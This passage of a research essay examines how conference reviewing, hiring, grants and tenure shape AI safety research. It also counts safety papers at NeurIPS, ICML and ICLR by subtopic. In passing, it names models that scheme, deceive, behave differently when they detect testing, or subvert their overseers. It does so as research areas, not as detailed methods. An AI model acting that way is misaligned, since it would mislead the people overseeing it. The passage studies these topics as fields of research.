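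The example exaggerates the gap somewhat. An exceptional paper probably does better than the average accepted one, and the 15% includes rejected papers that nearly got in. But the example leaves out the risk that a slow project produces nothing to submit. If that risk is one half, the slow project's expected number of acceptances falls to 0.44. A safety researcher who spends three years on a problem that nobody knows how to approach risks both having nothing to submit and having the paper rejected.

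Authors may not be submitting extra papers to hedge against rejection. In a survey of NeurIPS 2021 authors, the median predicted chance of acceptance was about 70%, while the actual acceptance rate was about 26%. Authors that optimistic have little reason to hedge. Selection would still favor prolific authors, whether or not they meant to hedge.

In one respect, researchers on unpopular topics might be better off with inconsistent reviewers than with consistent ones who share the prevailing taste. Suppose most reviewers dislike conceptual arguments about deceptive AI, but one committee in ten would accept such a paper. An author who tries four conferences then has a 34% chance of getting it accepted, compared with no chance if every committee followed the majority's taste.

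### Novelty, up to a point

Reviewers' tastes affect the mix of topics only if they persist when many reviewers judge the same kind of work. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found such a taste in medicine. They helped run a real competition for grants on endocrine-related disease at an American medical school. It drew 150 proposals, and 142 researchers each scored 15 randomly chosen proposals for likely impact on a scale of 1 to 10. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

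To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical subject terms, and the researchers calculated the share of each proposal's term pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. After they controlled for the applicant's publication record, the subject matter and features such as length, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points below the least novel. Scores rose with novelty among the more conventional proposals, but the penalty came largely from the most novel fifth.

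Boudreau and colleagues could not randomize a proposal's novelty separately from its other qualities, and they accept that very novel proposals may be less promising on average. They did assign evaluators at random, which supports a causal claim about expertise. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, with a gap of about one point between the closest and the most distant. The researchers suggest that experts notice more flaws. If the same holds in machine learning, assigning safety papers to safety specialists could lower the papers' scores, even if the specialists rank them more sensibly.

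Conference reviewers judge finished work, so they can evaluate results, whereas grant evaluators have only a plan. Reviewing safety research on systems that do not exist yet is more like evaluating a grant proposal.

Evidence from ICLR suggests that reviewers overlook unusual papers rather than punish them. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compares review scores from 2017 to 2025 with a measure of how much each paper later changed the direction of research, and reports no correlation. If reviewers had been turning away the most disruptive papers, the 280 papers that ICLR rejected and then accepted in a later year should have been more disruptive than papers it never rejected, but the medians were almost identical, at 0.758 and 0.759. This comparison includes only papers that were eventually accepted. The same analysis found no later trace of 71% of rejected papers,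 and the influence that abandoned ideas would have had can't be measured.

### What successful papers emphasize

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) studied what the field values by examining the 100 most highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The study marked, sentence by sentence, each quality presented as a merit. Performance appeared in 96% of papers, generalization to other data or tasks in 89%, and building on past work in 88%. Quantitative evidence, efficiency and novelty each appeared in more than three quarters.

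Novelty in these papers nearly always meant a new method or theoretical result. Very few authors presented a philosophical argument, or the use of an existing method in a new area, as their contribution. Only 15% of the papers explained how the work connected to a need in society, and 98% never mentioned possible bad effects.

Safety work can fit these values well. Birhane and colleagues' examples include praise for a training procedure's accuracy under attack and a claim to the first attack algorithm for a particular threat. Both come from research on robustness, which some counts include in AI safety. Robustness researchers can report a better score on an established test, which isn't possible for an argument about why a future system might resist correction.

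The sample shows what successful authors chose to say, and authors write partly to please reviewers. It includes no rejected papers for comparison, so it cannot show that these qualities caused acceptance. The papers also predate a NeurIPS rule, in place by 2021, that required every reviewer to comment on whether authors had adequately addressed their work's limitations and potential harm to society.

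### The reasons reviewers give for rejection

Because ICLR publishes its reviews, researchers can study reviewers' objections directly. *AppliedScientist* (2026), a paper on software that revises research papers, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model to classify every criticism of 500 randomly selected rejected ICLR submissions. Problems of execution, such as missing comparisons, weak evidence or unclear writing, accounted for 48% of rejections. Problems with the idea, such as too little novelty or significance, accounted for 35%, and the other 17% involved both. The exact split is uncertain because it depends on one model's reading of the reviews.

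When the software added experiments and rewrote unclear passages, the AI reviewer in the study usually dropped its objections about evidence but rarely changed its assessment of novelty or significance. Human reviewers may be more flexible, but a researcher can do less in response to "not novel enough" than to a complaint about a missing experiment.

*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that a paper's overall rating correlates most strongly with its contribution score, followed by its soundness score. This suggests that reviewers give ideas a lot of weight, which would put a safety paper they consider careful but unimportant at a disadvantage. The correlation does not show why reviewers found a contribution small, or whether they formed an overall impression first and chose the other scores to match.

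Reviewers also differ in how they judge novelty. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) examined 182 ICLR 2025 papers whose reviews discussed novelty at length. Some reviewers judged the paper as a whole, while others compared each claimed contribution with earlier work. A safety researcher who applies a known technique to a neglected danger might do badly under the first approach and better under the second, if the reviewer counts the new application as a contribution.

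Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, studied more than 28,000 ICLR submissions and concluded that factors beyond scientific novelty, including how the review process unfolds, significantly shape the outcome. Disagreement among reviewers also matters, but its effect is small. A paper that splits reviewers can have the same average score as one they all find acceptable. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used the scores and decisions of 28,476 papers to estimate that a paper needed an average only about 0.04 points higher to offset each extra point of spread in its scores. Low scores therefore hurt a controversial safety paper far more than the disagreement itself.

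### Better performance as the price of entry

Many machine learning papers propose a method and show that it beats the state of the art, the best published result on a given test. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* that this has become too much of a requirement. Conference guidelines ask reviewers to consider novelty, significance and relevance, but those are hard to judge, so reviewers use performance as a stand-in.

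Karl's team argue that this affects which projects researchers choose as well as what happens to finished papers. Researchers who have to publish regularly pick projects that are unlikely to end in a negative result, by which the team mean a method that performs no better than existing ones. Fewer people try speculative ideas, because a unique idea that doesn't improve performance gets little reward. Researchers without much computing power are at a further disadvantage where beating the best result takes expensive training runs. And because nobody publishes the failures, other groups spend money repeating them.

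Karl and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and do not measure how many ideas researchers abandon. They disclose that they have had some papers rejected for uncompetitive results. They acknowledge that theory, benchmarks and surveys get published too, so the argument applies mainly to papers that propose methods.

Karl's team distinguish negative results about new methods from negative results about existing ones, and think the second kind is better regarded. In safety research, someone who shows that a widely used safeguard fails has a negative result about an existing method, and possibly a new attack to present as the contribution. Someone like Alice in Wentworth's story, who spends months learning that a promising approach to eliciting latent knowledge won't work, has a negative result about a method nobody else was using. She may have saved others months of the same work, but reviewers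 have much less to reward. Conferences could therefore readily accept research that breaks safety measures and still discourage people from developing new ones.

### Complicated methods, theory and frank criticism

Some safety researchers who want their field to be closer to mainstream machine learning think reviewers favor complicated methods over simple ones that work. They also think reviewers favor theory even though theoretical papers on deep learning now tend to have less influence. They say young reviewers are often more interested in pointing out errors than in weighing a paper as a whole.

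If reviewers overvalue theory, the mathematical parts of agent foundations should have an advantage at conferences. That would conflict with the complaint that academia only rewards experiments on current systems. Both could be partly true, since reviewers may like proofs about neural networks already in use but have little interest in proofs about idealized agents. Neither the NeurIPS experiments nor the study of highly cited papers compares acceptance rates for theory and experiment, so they cannot settle the question.

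The same critics still defend anonymous review. Computer scientists rarely criticize each other's work openly, so review may be the only place an early-career researcher gets frank comments from strangers. It also exposes small groups to people who don't share their assumptions, and sets a minimum standard of technical competence. Even a noisy process can improve papers before anyone reads them, because authors anticipate objections and run extra experiments. The critics prefer review to judging research by upvotes, which is roughly how online forums rank posts.

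That defense is strongest for work that reviewers can check. An outsider can spot a gap in a proof or point out that somebody published the idea in 2015, but is less able to judge whether solving the problem would reduce the risk of catastrophe. An outsider's low score for significance may be a guess on a question that safety specialists also dispute.

### Instructions, growth and AI-written reviews

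Official review criteria leave reviewers plenty of room for personal taste. In 2021, NeurIPS asked reviewers to assess originality, quality, clarity and significance, but did not list beating the best previous result as a criterion. ICLR required reviewers to evaluate novelty in dedicated sections of their 2025 reviews. The required NeurIPS comment on societal impact covered the limits and possible harms of the submitted work. It gave no separate credit for preventing harm from other systems, so any credit for that had to come under significance.

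Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a danger. In the 2021 experiment, one set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. These numbers are small, and ethics flags mostly concern issues such as privacy, discrimination and consent. Still, the overlap gives little reason to expect reviewers to agree on how much a paper matters for a less familiar kind of harm.

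Submissions to ICLR grew from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, by Huang's count. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and counted 21,575 valid ones in 2025. Its reviewer pool grew about as fast, so it had roughly one submission per reviewer in both years. These totals don't measure how many of the new reviewers understand a given safety topic.

Growth in submissions has not clearly made decisions more arbitrary. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no increase between 2014 and 2021, while submissions grew more than fivefold. Huang, an independent researcher, estimated from public scores that two ICLR committees would disagree 20–25% of the time, with no robust trend from 2017 to 2025. His method understated the disagreement in the 2021 experiment, probably in part because reviewers see each other's comments before settling on final scores, and the method treats the resulting convergence as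 agreement about quality.

Some reviewers now use AI to write their reviews. Huang cites an estimate by Liang and colleagues that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences in 2023 and 2024. The estimate for ICLR 2024 was 10.6%. Models have since become much better at this kind of writing, so the share has probably risen.

The effect of AI reviewing on safety papers depends on the criteria the AI applies. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) includes a checklist for AI reviewers that treats a perceived lack of novelty as one of the most common and serious reasons for rejection. The checklist also has the AI check whether a paper clearly improves on state-of-the-art methods. AI reviewers given instructions like these would apply existing preferences more uniformly. If many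 reviewers relied on the same model, two committees might agree more often without judging papers any better, and the author of an unusual paper would be less likely to get a sympathetic reviewer.

### Testing the framing directly

None of these studies separates reviewers' reactions to catastrophic risk from their reactions to the work itself. An experiment could do so by giving different reviewers the same research with two framings. For example, a study of whether a language model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested could be presented either as evidence about losing control of advanced AI or as a problem of reliable evaluation. Only the title, abstract, introduction and discussion would differ between the two versions.

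The organizers would need several dozen finished papers not yet posted online, because a reviewer who recognized the preprint would know which version was original. They would randomly assign each reviewer one version of a paper and collect separate scores for soundness, novelty, significance and overall merit. They should also recruit both safety specialists and general machine learning researchers. A penalty only among the generalists would suggest unfamiliarity, which would be a less likely explanation if the specialists showed the penalty too.

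The experiment would need only about 360 reviews, or six each for 60 papers, to detect a half-point difference between the framings with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that scores vary as much as they did in the medical grant competition, where the standard deviation was 1.7 points after allowing for differences between proposals and evaluators. Detecting a quarter-point difference would take about 1,450 reviews. NeurIPS has already shown that a conference can duplicate papers without telling the committees, with ethics board approval and a general notice to authors in the call for papers.

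If reviewers marked down the catastrophic framing, authors could rewrite the introduction and keep the topic, which would hide the research's purpose without changing the research much. A finding of no penalty would not address Skade's main complaint, which was about problems that do not produce quick results. To test that complaint, the organizers would need a third version of some papers that kept the central argument but left out the experiments. Reviewers would have good reason to score this version lower, so the organizers would have to ask them separately how important the question was and how well the paper answered it.

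## What hiring, tenure and grants count, and whether they move topics

Hiring committees and grant panels judge a researcher's whole record, so a small disadvantage at each conference can add up over a career. How much it adds up depends on how many papers a job requires and on whether researchers change topics when the rewards change. There are rough figures for paper counts in machine learning, but most research on changing topics comes from medicine.

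### How many papers an academic job takes

According to career figures that some safety researchers critical of conference reviewing collected in 2022, PhD students at top departments such as Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon published a median of two lead-author papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR during their five- or six-year degrees. Students who became professors at top universities usually had at least eight papers when they graduated, and commonly about ten. The most anyone had was 18.

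The higher figures may include papers that the student did not lead, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. Both are probably out of date, because NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2021 and committees have presumably come to expect longer publication lists.

A bar this far above the median magnifies even small differences between topics, as in the earlier example of a four-paper hiring rule. Suppose ambitious students average four papers on one topic and three on another. If papers arrive at random at those rates (a Poisson distribution), 5.1% of the first group and 1.2% of the second reach eight papers. The topic that yields a quarter fewer papers produces less than a quarter as many qualified candidates. Real students' paper counts vary more than this, which weakens the effect. Under a more uneven spread with the same averages (a geometric distribution),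 16.8% and 10.0% reach eight.

Hiring committees may also read too much into early output. The computer scientist Samuel Way reports, in a University of Colorado Boulder release carried by Newswise, that only about a fifth of researchers follow the career pattern usually attributed to professors, in which output rises to a peak after about five years and then slowly declines. According to the release, belief in this pattern has encouraged hiring committees to look for young, prolific publishers. A student who spends a PhD on one slow problem does badly by that standard, even though early output predicts less about the rest of a career than committees assume.

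### Citations and the size of a topic

Committees also look at citations, often through the h-index. A researcher's h-index is the largest number *n* for which they have at least *n* papers with at least *n* citations each. Someone with a single paper cited 10,000 times has an h-index of 1, while someone with 20 papers cited 20 times each has an h-index of 20. The measure favors people who write many papers. Like any citation count, it also disadvantages people who work on small topics.

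Citations vary widely between parts of machine learning. In the 2022 figures, the two main robotics conferences published about as many papers as CVPR, the main computer vision conference, but the average vision paper received far more citations. ACL, the leading conference on language, drew about a fifth of CVPR's total citations. A safety topic that few people study would likewise receive fewer citations per paper, even if reviewers accepted every paper on it. But it could catch up. Language research grew quickly once powerful pretrained models made it easier to enter, and CVPR papers from 2020 received only two to three times as many citations as ACL papers.

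Within the field as a whole, a few papers receive most of the citations. Of 5,155 papers from 2016 at 12 conferences, the top 1% received 52.7% of all citations, and the bottom half received 2.8%. One paper, which introduced the training algorithm Adam, accounted for 11.6%. Adam appeared at ICLR in 2015, so the data are rough. Citations are also concentrated among individual researchers. Among 26,381 researchers who led at least one top-conference paper between 2016 and 2020, the top 1% received 35.5% of the citations to papers they had led.

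In principle, such inequality should encourage risky projects, since one great success is worth more than dozens of modest papers. But a student applying for jobs usually can't wait for a great success the way an established professor can, because most projects never become one and citations take years to accumulate. The number of accepted papers therefore matters more at that stage.

Early citations also predict later ones. Among people who led their first top-conference paper in 2015, citations to their 2016–17 papers correlated at 0.55 with citations to their 2018–20 papers, both on a logarithmic scale. The earlier figure accounts for about 30% of the variation in the later one. Part of this correlation must come from ability. But early success also brings better students, more money and better-known collaborators, and people who stay on a popular topic benefit from its popularity in both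 periods.

### What department rankings leave out

CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments, counts the papers their faculty publish at a fixed list of selective conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It does not count papers in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, workshop papers, Alignment Forum posts, or papers at specialist meetings such as the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. It splits credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a professor who is one of 20 authors of a safety benchmark earns the department credit for a twentieth of a paper.

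To combine areas of computer science, the site adds one to a department's count in each area and takes the geometric mean of the results, which rewards breadth. One more credit in machine learning raises that area's factor by 2% for a department that already has 49, while a department's first credit in another area doubles that area's factor.

The ranking has no separate area for safety, so a NeurIPS paper on deceptive AI counts under machine learning, the same as one on image generation. This does not penalize safety as a topic, but it gives a department no extra reason to hire its first safety professor, and work published in journals or on forums earns no credit. Prospective students and administrators read such rankings, though it is hard to know how much the rankings influence any particular hire.

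### Advisors' grants and students' topics

Advisors' grants largely determine what students study, because students are expensive. In 2022 a US graduate student cost about $100,000 a year, or more than $500,000 over a PhD. The median National Science Foundation grant in computer science was very roughly $500,000, enough for about one student. Company awards were rarer and typically $50,000 or $100,000, enough to fund a student for a year at most.

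Many professors, even at top departments, rely on money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. These grants can be highly restrictive, which limits what the students they fund can work on. To study a topic no agency has asked for, a professor has to find another half a million dollars per student.

Some students at top departments meet their advisor for only an hour a month, but the advisor still influences them, because they tend to imagine the advisor's reaction when they make decisions and they learn from older students in the group. So students in university labs seem to inherit topics, much as the labs in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation inherited methods.

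### What it costs to redirect a scientist

If grants keep researchers on some topics, funders might also use them to move researchers to others, though in medicine, at least, this is expensive. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest US funder of medical research. Scientists usually propose their own projects to the NIH, but the agency also sets aside roughly $2–3 million for each competition it runs on a narrow topic, such as pediatric brain tumors.

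Myers measured how far each scientist would have to move from their usual topics to enter each competition. He used an algorithm that compares the scientist's earlier papers with the competition announcement and adds up the topics they share, giving rarer ones more weight. Other things equal, a shared topic that appears in one document in 10,000 counts a hundred times as much as one that appears in one in 100. He then used scientists' applications to infer how much they dislike changing topics, for example when they skipped a generous competition far from their usual work and entered a smaller one closer to it. His model also accounts for the number of rivals they could expect.

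Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* found that moving one standard deviation further from past work deterred scientists as much as a fourfold increase in expected funding attracted them. One standard deviation is a short move. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, the paper's appendix says it is about the gap between testing a dengue vaccine in the same species and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

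Scientists overwhelmingly preferred competitions close to their existing research. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a competition's topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of a one-standard-deviation change in research topic at an extra $1 million a year. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million for a 30% change in research, a common change in the data. That is far more than any of the NIH's common grants provide.

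Winning a grant temporarily changed what scientists studied. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the competition. Both effects faded after four to five years.

These results suggest that publication rewards do not easily change what established researchers study. Someone who would need four times the money to move from one virus to another is unlikely to change topics because reviewers slightly favor a different one. If safety researchers are like NIH applicants, career rewards would shape the field mostly by affecting who works in it.

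But NIH staff told Myers that they used these competitions to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, and the then director of its mental health institute wrote that they supported high-risk work that might fare badly in ordinary peer review. Scientists may already have disliked these topics, in which case the results would understate how much money generally influences what scientists study. The competitions may still be the right comparison for neglected safety questions, which are also often ones few people already want to study. Myers also found that targeted research may be worth its extra cost, because more productive scientists pursued these grants.

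Factors other than money also keep people out of a topic. In other research that Myers describes, scientists from neighboring fields moved into a field after one of its leading figures died early, perhaps because there was less competition or a gatekeeper was gone.

### Funding that forgives early failure

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a University of Utah scientist, asked the NIH to fund three projects. Its reviewers liked two but thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave him the grant but strongly recommended that he drop the third project. He put almost all his effort into it instead, even though failure would have ended his funding, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the result. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) use this story to ask what would happen if funders removed the threat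 of losing funding after a failure.

Manso modeled the choice between a familiar approach and an untested one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a familiar method succeeds half the time each year. A new method has a 30% chance of success in the first year. If it succeeds, its chance rises to 90% in the second year, and if it fails, the researcher can return to the familiar method. Over two years, the familiar method averages 1 success and the new one 0.92, so a researcher paid per success avoids the new method. If a first-year failure ends the grant, the gap widens, with averages of 0.75 and 0.57. If only the second year counts, the new method does better, averaging 0.62 successes to the familiar method's 0.50. A funder who wants exploration should therefore tolerate early failure and reward later success.

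The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US funder, appoints investigators for about five years without tying them to a project. Investigators see the first review as lenient, and the second depends much more on performance. They submit only their five best papers for renewal, though they publish an average of 29 in the first five years. Investigators it does not renew get two more years of funding. The standard National Institutes of Health grant usually lasts three to five years, pays for a defined project and is hard to renew after a failure.

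Azoulay and his coauthors compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, who still depended mainly on the NIH. To make the groups more comparable, they estimated each scientist's probability *p* of being chosen by HHMI from factors such as gender, career age, type of laboratory, earlier high-impact papers and earlier NIH funding. One of their methods weights each prize winner by *p*/(1 − *p*), so a prize winner with a 50% chance gets a weight of 1 and one with a 10% chance gets a weight of 1/9.

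By the team's preferred estimates, HHMI's support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators used more novel keywords than the comparison group, and their keywords were more likely to change after appointment. They also published 35% more flops (papers with fewer citations, adjusted for age, than the investigator's least-cited earlier paper).

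The scientists published 39% more papers and 35% more flops, so the proportion of flops barely changed, while the proportion of papers in the top percentile rose by about 41%. Azoulay and colleagues take the extra flops as a sign of riskier bets, but the change in keywords is better evidence of exploration, because it does not depend on how many papers a lab produces.

The biggest weakness is that HHMI's selection panel may have spotted promise that no publication record shows, and the team had no data on the people HHMI narrowly turned down. HHMI investigators also had relatively large budgets, so money could explain part of the gain. A review on the blog Nintil called the effect perhaps too good to be true and expressed doubt that a program this selective could grow much larger. Azoulay shares that doubt about growth.

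Between 2003 and 2008, NIH panels gave grant applications from HHMI investigators worse scores than those from the comparison group. Perhaps the panels disliked exploratory work, as many medical researchers complain, which would matter to anyone who works on unfashionable questions. The investigators may also have taken less care over their applications because they had a generous second source of money.

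### Before and after tenure

Tenure removes the threat of losing a job over a failed project, so researchers' work after tenure should show what they choose to study without that threat. A 2025 study of more than 12,000 US faculty members in 15 disciplines found that publication rates usually rise steeply during the tenure track and peak just before tenure. After tenure, they stay high in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry but fall substantially in fields such as mathematics and sociology.

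Faculty also do more novel, high-risk research after tenure, and fewer of their papers become highly cited. The study links these changes to tenure rather than aging by comparing people at the same career age who received tenure in different years, and by comparing careers with and without tenure. This is about the clearest evidence that career pressure affects what scientists work on, because the same people change their research once the pressure is gone.

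HHMI investigators explored more and had more hits, while newly tenured faculty explored more and had fewer. HHMI's second review may explain the difference, because HHMI tolerates failure for a few years and then expects results, whereas tenured faculty can fail and face few demands afterward. But HHMI's money and careful selection could explain the gap just as well, so the comparison supports Manso's theory only weakly.

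Individual researchers also differ a lot from the average. If only a fifth follow the standard curve of rising and falling output, many professors probably change little at tenure, and others may have taken risks all along.

### From medicine to machine learning

Switching topics is expensive in medicine partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000 and is often useful for only some kinds of research. Machine learning researchers use similar processors and software for most topics, and their projects take only months, so they can probably switch more easily than medical researchers. Most of them moved to deep learning once it began to outperform other methods, but few of the earlier leaders remained at the top, because their skills in statistics and optimization did not transfer well.

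Some changes of topic must be harder than others. Someone who studies robustness can start testing language models for deception with familiar tools and submit the work to the same conferences. Someone who wants to work on agent foundations has to learn different mathematics and find new colleagues, and may have nothing to publish for years. Publication rewards could therefore move people fairly easily between experimental safety topics but draw few into theoretical ones. If so, most safety researchers can change topics more easily than the evidence from medicine suggests, though that evidence may be about right for moves into agent foundations.

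The length of funding also matters. Five years of HHMI support would span about 15 deadlines at the three big conferences, enough time for a researcher to fail at several projects and recover. A short safety fellowship offers far less protection, even if its sponsors don't press for results.

Tenure may also affect topic choice less in machine learning than it does elsewhere, because students do much of the professors' research, as in biology. A tenured professor can accept three years without a paper, but the student doing the work has to look for a job afterwards. The professor either gives the risky question to a student whose job prospects would suffer if the project failed or works on it alone. Selecting students who don't want academic jobs would help, though many other employers also look at publications.

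The other big difference is that companies compete for the same people. Rowan Zellers, who built systems that combine language and vision, turned down all his faculty offers in 2022 to join OpenAI. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, he explains that building such a system and showing that it scales might take years of students' time and more than $100,000 in computing, so a professor who did this could not write many papers. He also thought he would probably have to change direction by the time he came up for tenure, around seven years later. Myers's scientists had no comparable employer that would pay them to continue the same research.

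Academic incentives changed where researchers like Zellers worked and not what they studied. But moving to a company is an option only for people whose topics a company wants. Zellers expected that at any company, the problems he cared about would have to fit its products to some degree, and he was comfortable with that. A researcher who makes deployed models more reliable can probably find the same fit, but it would be much harder for someone trying to show that a planned model can't be made safe.

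## What the conference proceedings show

Most of the evidence on scientists changing topics comes from medicine, but machine learning also has a public record. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR publish every paper they accept, so anyone can count how many concern safety and which questions they address. These counts are good evidence about the mix of topics, but weaker evidence about whether career rewards produced it.

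### Classifying every accepted paper

The figures on growth in safety papers mentioned earlier come from a project that classified all 55,794 papers the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. NeurIPS 2026 has not happened yet, so the 2026 data cover only ICLR and ICML.

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to classify it into one of four classes: AI safety (problems with the most advanced models and with misalignment), truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subtopics and scored how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point scale. The team published the model's reasoning for every safety paper.

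| Conference year | Safety papers among all accepted | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 of 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 of 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML) | 999 of 11,979 | 8.3% |

About 91% of the 2,328 safety papers date from 2024 or later. The conferences accepted 35% more papers in 2024 than in 2023, and 3.7 times as many safety papers. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably explains much of the timing, because it gave researchers a widely used system whose failures they could study. The three conferences have similar shares of safety papers, so the growth does not come from one set of organizers.

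Because safety papers are so rare, wrongly labeling even 1% of the other papers as safety would have added about 535 false entries, nearly a quarter of all the papers the model labeled as safety. The error rate was lower than that in 2019, when the model found only nine safety papers among 2,701 and so cannot have wrongly labeled more than about 0.3% as safety. It may make more mistakes on recent papers, since an abstract about fine-tuning a chatbot now often uses the vocabulary of alignment whatever the paper's purpose.

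Authors also write abstracts with reviewers in mind. If safety has become a selling point, some researchers will have added the word to work they would have done anyway, much as Byrnes expected professors with an AGI safety endowment to do. Part of the increase would then come from a change in how people describe their research.

### Which topics the papers cover

| Subtopic | What researchers do | Papers | Share of safety papers |
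|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study what happens inside trained models | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models resist inputs designed to fool them | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their failures | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other protections around models | 199 | 8.5% |
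| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI on work that people cannot easily check | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether models can do harmful things | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | Watch models for signs of bad behavior | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | Study risks from AI systems that interact | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that hide their aims or mislead people | 34 | 1.5% |
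| Agent foundations | Develop theory about goal-directed agents | 27 | 1.2% |

Another 26 papers are on policy and governance, and eight are on strategy and forecasting. Nine are on control, which means getting useful work out of an AI that may be trying to subvert its overseers. Five are on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait in order to study it. Three are on biological risk and two are on the welfare of AI systems.

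The top four subtopics make up 73% of the papers. In most of that work, a researcher can run experiments on an existing model and report a number, such as how often an attack succeeds. Scheming and agent foundations together make up 2.6%. This is roughly the pattern to expect if Skade's complaint is right.

This pattern would also appear if some topics were new. Adversarial robustness was the largest subtopic from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, and work on scheming, monitoring and dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing. Control only took shape as a research area around 2024, so an eight-year total makes it look more neglected than it is.

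Some topics seem to get much more attention outside the conferences. Shallow Review's *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of a survey of the safety field, lists 22 papers on control and six on safeguards. The conference totals are nine on control and 199 on safeguards. The two counts use different categories, and the survey selects work its compilers consider notable, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a difference this large suggests that the dedicated safety community has different priorities from those reflected in the proceedings.

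### Newcomers and converts

The 2026 count also looked for links between the papers and the organized safety community. It searched each paper's first page and acknowledgments for names from its own list of safety organizations, training programs and funders, then used a language model to check whether each match was a real connection. The list includes the big AI companies. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51.

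In 2019, five of the nine safety papers (56%) had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could retrieve did (16%). The share fell because the number of papers without a connection grew faster, from four to 804.

One more or fewer connected paper would change a share based on nine papers by 11 percentage points, so the overall totals give a steadier comparison. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available text had a connection, which means the share before 2026 must have averaged about a third. Even by this comparison, the share halved in 2026. The team estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

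The growth could come from mainstream researchers taking up safety topics or from safety researchers leaving harder questions for publishable ones. Most of it must come from mainstream researchers, because there were so few earlier safety authors. The three conferences accepted just 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022. Even if everyone who wrote them had switched to a more publishable topic, they could hardly have written 999 papers in 2026.

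The second could be serious and still barely show up in the totals if newcomers publish most of the papers. Suppose 100 people worked on agent foundations in 2020 and 40 of them now each publish one interpretability paper a year. Agent foundations would have lost 40% of its researchers, but their papers would make up only 4% of the 2026 count.

A paper without a tracked connection can also come from someone who cares a great deal about catastrophe. The 804 would include such work by a professor who paid for it with an ordinary university grant. They would also include the one paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) that a computer vision student wrote before going back to vision.

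### Why another count found three times as many

One of the safety researchers who compiled the 2022 career figures reviewed the NeurIPS 2021 papers by hand and judged about 2% of them safety-related. The 2026 classification puts the 2021 share at 0.7% for the three conferences together. The researcher's group thought the share should be above 30%, so it had no obvious reason to overcount.

The definitions probably account for most of the gap. In 2022 many researchers used "ML safety" for a wide range of work on reliability. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, an announcement of a workshop that explicitly discussed existential risk, listed robustness and monitoring among its areas, with monitoring including the discovery of unexpected model behavior. *MLSN 3 NeurIPS Safety Paper Roundup*, an issue of a safety newsletter, featured a collection of more than 700,000 images of over 1,000 unusual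 species, which is useful for testing whether an image classifier detects unfamiliar images. The 2026 project had a separate class for reliability, and a language model following its instructions would probably put many such papers there.

Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory also arrived at 2%, but as a share of all AI research. The observatory's definition, given in *How we define AI safety tools*, is broad too. It covers research on making sure that AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world conditions with minimal side effects, which would include a good deal of ordinary engineering. The two figures match by coincidence, since they are based on different definitions and different sets of papers.

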